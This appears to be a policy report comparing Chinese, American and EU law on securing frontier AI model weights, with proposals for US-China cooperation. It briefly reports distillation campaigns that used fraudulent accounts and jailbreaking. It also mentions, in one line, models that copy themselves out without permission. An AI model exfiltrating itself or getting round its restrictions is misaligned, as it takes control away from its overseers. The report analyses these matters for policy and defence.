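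S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and did not have to. Members complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Answering a related question, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary testing scheme that President Trump ordered on 2 June. The scheme lets developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release.

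The order dealt with who could use a model and did little to secure the weights. China's draft catalogue would do almost the reverse, requiring licenses for transfers of weights without restricting online access.

The US has tried to control model weights directly. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the largest models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A 2023 executive order required developers of very large models to report how they secured their weights, until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

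### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items, chiefly Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Mayer Brown points out that if Congress thinks the department needs this power, the department probably did not already have it, which raises doubts about the June letter. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it.

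The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government much more access to AI companies. It would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A third bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities to federal authorities. Neither of these two bills seems close to passing.

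Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The new Congress may also decide whether the state laws stay in force. Wiley notes that the Trump administration wants one federal AI law to replace the patchwork of state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If a federal law replaced California's and New York's laws without including a security clause, American model weights would have less legal protection than they have now.

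### The EU's duty to secure the most capable models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to directly requiring developers to protect model weights. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that their failures or misuse could harm society on a large scale. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the Act's preamble, this protection includes preventing model theft and accidental leaks, and the things to secure include weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

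The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and in China's draft catalogue. The 2.5-trillion-parameter model from the export-control example, at about 3 × 10^25 operations, would be covered in Europe but not in California. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

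Article 55 binds any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, so the duty covers weights before release. If DeepSeek or Alibaba trains a closed model for European customers, EU law gives the company a more specific duty to secure the weights than any Chinese AI rule does. Article 55 may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

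The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to withdraw a model, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California and a maximum of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under China's Cybersecurity Law. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers.

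#### The Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes the vague term "adequate" somewhat more specific. Following the Code is an accepted way to show compliance, and companies that don't follow it must prove adequate security by other means.

Signatories must first state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list has to include outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders. That is roughly RAND's SL3. The Code does not demand protection against the best state hackers, which would be SL4 or SL5. It then sets out measures for unreleased weights:

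- a register of every device and location that holds them
- encryption in storage and in transit
- access only for people and software that need it, with regular reviews
- background checks on staff and contractors who can read or change the weights, or might obtain such access
- checks of training data for signs of tampering

A signatory can use other measures that achieve the same goal. The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the model's weights, and it does not apply to a model weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download. Because Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models, their releases reduce the number of models that companies in Europe must guard under the Code.

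The Code also sets a reporting deadline for an event that California's law largely leaves out. A signatory that suffers a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights, must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days, even if nobody has died.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer. Non-signatories remain subject to Article 55.

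### Theft and sabotage in EU law

The EU leaves most criminal law to its member states, so the punishment for stealing trade secrets depends on the country. The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 harmonises only civil law on trade secrets. Its definition of a trade secret uses nearly the same three tests as Chinese law. A court can award lost profits, the infringer's unfair profits or a sum based on licence fees, but the directive provides no punitive damages. It also bars member states from limiting employees' use of skills they honestly gained at work, and protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

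Germany's national criminal law adds penalties of up to three years in prison for trade-secret theft, or up to five if the offender knows that someone will use the secret abroad. Like China, Germany treats foreign use as an aggravating factor, but the Chinese maximum is three times as long.

Prosecutors in Europe sometimes have more success with other laws. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian former employee of the chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison for breaching EU sanctions by passing chip-making information to Russia. A sanctions charge would not work against a thief who sent the same files to China or the United States, since neither is under comparable sanctions.

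On sabotage, the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires every participating state to make it a crime, except in minor cases, to seriously hinder a system or to delete, damage or alter its data intentionally and "without right". Altering data is an offence in itself, so a prosecutor need not show that the cluster stopped working. The maximum sentence must be at least two years, or at least five if the attack causes serious damage.

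### The three systems side by side

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | General computer-crime offences; five years or more from a loss of 50,000 yuan | Up to 10 years, from a loss of $5,000 | National offences; maximum of at least 2 years, or 5 for serious damage |
| Theft | Up to 10 years; up to 15 if for any foreign recipient | Up to 10 years; up to 15 if meant to benefit a foreign government | National offences; shared civil remedies |
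| Duty to secure weights | General network and data duties; no binding rule names weights | No specific federal duty; California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 | Article 55, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Vetting of staff | Compulsory for some posts at designated organisations, critical infrastructure and some holders of important data | No general duty for private developers | Code of Practice: people with access to unreleased weights |
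| Limits on travel | Exit bans in law; approval for senior AI staff, known only from press reports | No approval system | No approval system |
| Export control | No entry for large models in the 2025 catalogue; October 2026 draft would add one; temporary registration in force | No weights rule that officials enforce; June 2026 order on two models, withdrawn | No specific entry for weights |
| Incident reporting | Four hours for most companies, above a severity threshold | California 15 days, New York 72 hours from 2027; weights only after death or injury | Code of Practice: five days for theft of weights |
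| State access to companies | Security agencies can demand data without a court order | Warrants, subpoenas and secret surveillance orders; voluntary early access to models | Commission can demand documents and test models; national agencies have their own powers |
| Openness of the record | Officials choose many of the cases the public sees | Public court files, but also private export letters | Public laws; cases scattered across national courts |

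### Is China's system stricter?

China's rules are usually stricter for **people**, and the gap is widest on travel. American and German researchers need no permission to leave for a conference in Beijing, while Bloomberg's sources say that a senior Alibaba researcher needs approval for any trip abroad. The US and EU systems can both stop a suspect from leaving during a criminal case, but neither is known to keep anything like a list of AI staff who need approval to travel.

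The US government controls people differently, by nationality. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The June letter applied this rule to Anthropic's own employees, and for two weeks the company legally needed a licence to let some of its staff use models they may have helped to build. Chinese employees tend to bear the burden in both systems, because Beijing worries that they will take what they know abroad and Washington worries that they will take it back to China.

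The maximum sentence for stealing a trade secret from one domestic company for another is 10 years in both the US and China, and the American offence has no minimum loss. China is clearly stricter only when the secret goes abroad. In the US, much then depends on the foreign-government test. The judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions after finding that his conduct did not meet it.

China's written law on sabotage is harsher for small losses. A loss of 50,000 yuan, about $7,000, brings a minimum of five years under Article 286, while the American statute has no minimum sentence. A Chinese prosecutor can avoid the minimum by choosing another charge, as happened with the Beijing engineer who deleted his former employer's backups and received a suspended sentence. In the United States, Davis Lu received four years in prison for conduct that was not obviously worse. Two cases prove little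 about average sentences, but they suggest that written penalties can be a poor guide to actual ones.

Which jurisdiction is strictest on companies depends on the duty. The EU is the strictest about securing model weights, since it has a binding rule, a detailed code and much larger fines. China's network rules cover more companies, including small developers well below the American and European thresholds. They also require outside testing of systems at level 3 of the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, while SB 53 lets a developer set its own standard. But a research cluster may be classified at only level 2, and no Chinese rule addresses who can copy a frontier model.

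China's background checks are compulsory where they apply, but it is not publicly known whether any leading AI developer has the status that triggers them. The EU's checks are voluntary, but they cover the people who could steal a model. In the US, developers decide whether to vet their staff, except that government contracts for classified work require clearances.

China's four-hour deadline for reporting incidents is by far the shortest. But Beijing would not necessarily hear about a stolen model first, because an incident must pass a severity test based largely on user data, service outages and financial loss. In the West, other laws can close some of the reporting gap. Listed American companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and European cloud providers generally have 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant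 one. A privately held developer in California whose weights were stolen could still say nothing for a long time, unless it had signed the European Code and the model fell under EU law.

Legal safeguards differ most on state access. A Chinese company that receives a request under the National Intelligence Law must keep it secret, and no Chinese AI company is known to have challenged a security agency in court. The American and European governments can also obtain a great deal from a company, and US surveillance orders can be secret too. But a US company can usually contest a demand before a judge, and it can win. In March 2026, a federal judge blocked parts of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk", which the company called retaliation for refusing to relax limits on military uses of its models. The government appealed.

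Even so, American pressure is not mild. After the June letter, OpenAI held talks with officials and limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. No statute required either step. The method was probably similar to the one Chinese managers encountered in their meetings with the Ministry of Commerce in June.

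None of the three governments controls model weights very well. China's draft would require licences for private transfers of the largest models' weights, which is stricter than anything the United States or the EU now enforces, but it would let a company publish those same weights after receiving an automatic licence. For now, China's temporary rule requires only registration. The United States is the only government known to have used an export order to cut off foreign users from a frontier model, and that order did not change where the weights were held.

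The public record is most open in the United States, where anyone can follow Ding's case from indictment to sentence and read why the judge threw out half the counts. Chinese courts and agencies publish only selected cases, often with company names removed, and China has never published its travel-approval rules. European laws are easy to read, but their enforcement is hard to follow because each country prosecutes in its own language and the security reports developers send to the AI Office are mostly confidential. The US record is also incomplete. The Commerce Department issued its June decision in a private letter, and the public learned of it because Anthropic switched off its models.

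## What does China's system mean for international cooperation on protecting model weights?

The United States and China share a reason to want each other's unreleased models well guarded. A criminal group that stole the weights of a model with strong hacking skills could use them to attack hospitals in either country, regardless of where the model was trained. But each government also regards the other as a likely thief. Much of the Chinese system exists to keep foreigners from learning what Chinese companies might be asked to show them under a security agreement.

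### A shared interest and a mutual suspicion

Criminals can do more harm with stolen weights than with an account on the developer's service, because the developer can ban an account or filter its requests.

Chinese scholars readily accept the wider point about misuse. Tsinghua CISS calls preventing misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. In another text, it warns that small groups could gain abilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories, which would benefit neither China nor the United States. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to jointly prevent AI misuse, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

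How an offer is framed seems to matter in Beijing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Graylin came away thinking that proposals about AI escaping human control were unlikely to win support, but that joint work against bad actors in cyber, biology and chemistry might. An offer to keep weights away from criminals would fit the second approach.

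Accusations and policies on both sides feed the suspicion. The MSS accuses the US National Security Agency of attacking China's time service. American prosecutors accused the Google engineer Linwei Ding of trying to help the Chinese state, though the judge found too little evidence of that. China's reported limits on its researchers' travel reflect a concern that foreigners will try to recruit or detain them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

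The conflict arises at the higher of RAND's security levels. The Chinese and American governments both gain if every frontier developer can hold off criminals, which requires SL3. At SL4 and SL5 the attacker is a capable state, so if China helped an American lab reach SL5, it would be helping to keep out its own Ministry of State Security.

### The distillation dispute

The most bitter dispute so far is over distillation. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. Google also described similar attempts against its Gemini models that month. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing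 Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) collects these figures in an argument for sanctions.

Washington responded in April. On the 22nd the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains. The next day the White House science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, blaming entities "principally based in China" for industrial-scale campaigns, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The memorandum described the use of proxy account networks and jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. It is addressed to federal agencies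 and creates no offence.

China answered each American escalation. In July, after American officials had talked of sanctions, it told the United States to stop politicising technology (China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026)). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms in a joint advisory on distillation. The foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as unfounded and as smears (Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026)). MOFCOM gave the fullest reply on 9 September. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

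Some of this is reasonably well established, because three competing developers independently reported similar conduct and can count the requests reaching their own services. MOFCOM called the accusations groundless but also defended distillation as common practice, so it is unclear whether it denies that the companies harvested the answers or only that doing so was wrong. The reported CAC inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests that Chinese regulators took at least part of the story seriously, though their concern seems to be Chinese data reaching Anthropic.

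The benefit to the Chinese companies is much less certain. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much ability a campaign transfers. It also calls it a novel question whether model outputs count as trade secrets. No court has ruled on the accusations, and none of them involves a copied weights file.

MOFCOM's comparison with American companies is only partly right, because an American firm that distils an open Chinese model usually has permission (DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it), while someone who opens thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil a model does not. The stronger Chinese argument is that American developers trained on web data without asking its owners. Just Security treats this as an obvious objection that any serious case for sanctions has to answer.

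The dispute over distillation affects talks about weights because American officials and legislators also call distillation "theft." A Chinese negotiator who hears a proposal to stop "model theft" may reasonably suspect that it is meant to get Beijing to accept the American position on distillation. An agreement about weights would need to define theft as copying the weight file itself and leave distillation for later.

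### Chinese rules that help or block cooperation

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authority. A company that breaks this rule can be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence.

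Suppose a thief takes an American developer's weights and stores them with a Chinese cloud company. The company can't send its login records directly to the FBI, even if it wants to. The FBI would have to request them through the two countries' justice ministries, under a mutual legal assistance agreement in force since 2001. A thief can copy the file elsewhere in hours, so a request that takes months will usually arrive too late.

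Article 36 probably doesn't cover an exchange of test methods with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, because the center neither judges cases nor enforces laws. The article may cover requests from the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, because the Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa* (执法), normally includes administrative regulators. If the office demanded security documents that a Chinese developer kept in Hangzhou, the developer might need Beijing's approval before it could comply.

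Other rules could block different kinds of cooperation:

| Rule | What it could stop | What would clear the way |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Foreigners inspecting a system that holds classified work | Declassification, or leaving that system out |
| Counter-Espionage Law | Outsiders collecting details of a cluster's defences | An official invitation |
| Technology export rules | Sharing unpublished cluster methods, or sending weights abroad for joint tests | Registration for some transfers now; perhaps a licence if the October draft becomes final |
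| Travel approval (known only from press reports) | Senior researchers attending tests or talks abroad | Permission for the trip |

Chinese executive agencies control everything in the last column, so if Beijing wanted an agreement, it could remove most of these obstacles without new legislation. The rules do more damage to unofficial cooperation. A Chinese security engineer who wants to exchange information with a counterpart at Google can't know in advance whether the MSS would treat a description of the cluster's defences as data related to national interests, so the safest course is to say nothing.

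American export controls are also an obstacle. Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology, which could include some security tools. An article in Just Security proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the list, with an exception for safety dialogues so that the sanctions would not cut off legitimate contact.

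Some Chinese rules would help. Serious incidents must be reported within four hours, so CAC could learn of a theft quickly if it met the severity threshold. Under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme, licensed firms already test systems against a written standard. Chinese criminal law also applies to crimes that Chinese citizens commit abroad, and its trade-secret offences protect foreign owners. Prosecutors could choose to charge a Chinese citizen who stole an American developer's weights.

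### The channels that exist

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes them as "setting up the table", with no concrete outcomes. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two countries' leaders agreed to hold a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

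President Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced two commitments on AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "SI", for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

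Asia Times (2026) had expected intellectual property to be near the top of the leaders' agenda, but the Chinese list of outcomes mentions neither it nor distillation. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement.

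On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

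None of these published texts or reported remarks mentions model weights. Either side could still use the incident channel to report a theft, since Bessent described it as a way to send prompt warnings about serious incidents, and neither side has published a definition of such incidents that excludes theft.

The 9 November Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a wider and looser arrangement. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the call sets no deadlines. Neither the United States nor China signed, so it can't connect the two governments, and none of its reported promises covers model weights.

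Researchers can also make contact through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, that launched in Paris in February 2025. It acts as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is useful for discussing test methods, but it is not a regulator and can't commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to protecting their model weights.

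The clearest international promise on weights with a Chinese signature is still Z.ai's voluntary one, in the Seoul commitments of 2024.

### Could the two sides agree on common security levels?

The two governments could agree on a scale like RAND's, with each level requiring the same measures in both countries, and promise to protect models with certain dangerous abilities at an agreed level. This would be meant to stop a criminal group from picking the worst-guarded lab in either country.

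This needs little trust, because officials would exchange documents about defences in general and neither side would have to reveal how a particular cluster works. Brookings recommends a similar starting point, with each side sharing its own methods for reducing narrowly defined technical risks. China's recommended standard for ordinary information security, GB/T 22080, already adopts the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and TC260 could likewise adopt an international standard for protecting weights.

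The legal obstacles to cooperation are small because published methods fall outside China's export controls. Terminology is a harder problem. A Chinese level 3 system and an American lab at SL3 have different protections, and both sides would have to use *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, only for security against theft. A common scale would also need a rule for access by a developer's own government, since the Ministry of State Security can ask a Chinese company for its model weights.

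Governments have little reason to cheat on an agreement to protect model weights, since a country that under-protects its models mainly hurts itself. Companies have more reason to cheat, because strict access limits slow research, and a lab in a hurry may claim a security level it hasn't reached. Each government would have to police its own developers, and neither currently has a rule setting a minimum security standard for weights.

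### Would either side report a theft to the other?

If criminals stole a dangerous American model, Washington might want Chinese cloud companies to watch for it. Warning Beijing that the weights were missing could also prevent a misunderstanding, since an attack on Chinese banks using the stolen model might otherwise look like an American operation.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing mechanism based on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' navies and air forces discuss dangerous encounters. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. Graylin's contacts in Shanghai pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, and suggested a common list of incident types, a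 reporting format and thresholds for raising the alarm. Such a channel can close when relations are worst. China suspended meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

A notice would need to help its recipient recognise the stolen file. The victim could send a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that reveals nothing about them. A cloud company could check its stored files against the code. But changing a single number in the file would change its code, so the check would find only copies that the thief had not altered.

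Article 36 would stop a Chinese developer from sending its logs directly to the FBI, but it would not stop the Chinese government from passing on a warning itself. If officials had classified the incident, the government would first have to declassify the relevant facts. The gap on the American side may be larger, because no general federal rule requires private developers to report stolen weights, and the US government might therefore have no information to share.

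Either government could break an agreement to report stolen or escaped models by keeping quiet. A government has little to gain from announcing a theft from its best lab, and if it suspects the other government, reporting the theft would amount to accusing it. The most workable agreement would probably cover only thefts by suspected criminals and models that copied themselves out without permission, leaving out thefts by governments, which worry intelligence agencies most.

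### What would a pledge not to steal weights be worth?

The United States and China have tried something similar. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to give its companies a commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had dropped sharply. But the decline had begun in 2014, so the pledge could not have caused all of it. By late 2018, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the pledge.

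The 2015 US-China pledge covered theft for commercial gain but not ordinary espionage. Theft of model weights doesn't fit neatly into either category. The same file could run a company's chatbot or help an army plan cyberattacks, so a spy agency could always claim a security purpose. A new pledge would have to cover theft of unreleased weights whatever the motive, and both countries' intelligence services would have to give up a very attractive target.

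Chinese law presents few obstacles to a pledge not to steal model weights, since the government can restrain its own agencies. The problem is the incentive to break it, because stolen weights could save a rival a whole training run and the victim may never learn who took them. China also has more to gain from theft at present. Just Security estimates that Chinese frontier models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, so the pledge would currently protect the United States more than China.

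Beijing would probably want something in return for cooperating. The most frequent request Graylin heard in Shanghai was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. He favours a conditional pilot that would delist a few firms, partly because it could be reversed. Sceptics reply that delisting gives China real capability in exchange for goodwill, an objection that would be strong if China offered only a promise nobody could check. Chinese contacts also told Graylin they did not expect the United States to honour agreements.

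A pledge could be useful even if governments didn't fully obey it, though labs shouldn't relax their defences because of it. It would give each government an agreed rule to cite when it caught the other breaking it, and it might make officials think harder before approving an operation.

### Can outsiders verify a lab's security?

Verification is meant to let each side see whether the other is complying. Neither side can do that now, which undermines the pledge and, to a lesser extent, common levels. Verification is also the hardest proposal to carry out, because an inspector's list of a cluster's weak points would help someone steal from it. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem, because they can count a plant's uranium without learning much that would help them steal it.

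A foreign inspection of a Chinese computing cluster would face almost every Chinese obstacle. The inspector would collect data on the defences of a cluster that might handle classified work, and Chinese engineers might need permission to explain it. US export law would also be an obstacle for a Chinese inspector visiting an American lab.

Without prompting from Graylin, several people he met supported international standards for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But these evaluations would test how models behave, which is much less intrusive than letting foreigners examine the servers. Graylin also reports a proposal for mutual recognition, in which each side would accept the other's test results.

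For security, each country's licensed testers could check its own labs against a common list and exchange only the results. China already has licensed testing firms for its protection scheme. Testers could also attack a replica of a lab's defences, with a dummy file in place of the weights, so that nobody from the other country needed access to the real cluster. Both methods are easy to cheat. A government could order its testers to report a good result, or show them one well-guarded cluster and train its best model in another. A pass would therefore be evidence of little more than that someone had thought about security.

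### What do open weights leave to protect?

Criminals can often download a capable model instead of stealing one. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5. If Chinese companies publish models a few months behind the American frontier, protecting an American model's weights mainly delays criminals' access to similar capabilities by those few months.

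Months of delay may be worthwhile because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. An agreement could also cover models developers never intend to publish, and open models before their release. Extending it to training code and cluster methods would help each country's companies more than it would protect the public.

The models most worth protecting are those that a developer judges too dangerous to publish. A promise to guard them achieves little if a company in the other country is allowed to publish something equivalent, so a serious agreement on weights would eventually have to address releases. Brookings would postpone red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have rebuilt some trust, which would probably take years. If the October draft becomes final, Beijing could impose such restrictions through its licences for open releases.

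In July, Chinese lab leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressuring them to close their models. The same month, Reuters reported talks about restricting foreign access to the best ones. Graylin thinks the consensus in favour of openness may not last as long as the labs believe. For now, that openness would make a deal on protecting weights lopsided, because the leading American companies have more secret weights to protect than their Chinese competitors.

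### Does strong security steady the rivalry?

One argument for protecting model weights is that a leading country can use some of its lead for safety testing if its weights are secure. If a rival can steal a new model within weeks, the leader gets no lasting benefit from being ahead, and a developer that pauses for three months of testing may lose the lead. Good defences against sabotage also help, because a country that trusts its own training runs has less reason to treat every unexplained failure as an attack.

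The opposing argument is that tightly secured labs leave each government guessing about the other's work. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states already deter each other from rushing for AI dominance, because each can sabotage the other's projects. If that is right, a lab that no foreign state could penetrate would remove the deterrent. A government that can't see what its rival is training may also assume the worst and speed up. China's travel approvals make this worse, since informal conversations at conferences have been one way each side learned about the other's concerns.

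The first argument seems stronger for theft by criminals, where keeping the weights secret does the other government no harm. Between the two states, much depends on whether each knows roughly how advanced the other's AI is. A developer can secure its weights and still let its government disclose how a model scored on tests for dangerous abilities. The exchange on testing that Bessent expected would be a small step toward such disclosure, although sharing a test method is easier than sharing a result.

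Chinese open releases currently help Washington judge how close the AI race is, though that isn't their purpose, because American analysts can download the models and measure them. If Beijing tightened its export rules and companies stopped publishing their weights, the weights would be safer from criminals, but Washington would find the race harder to judge.
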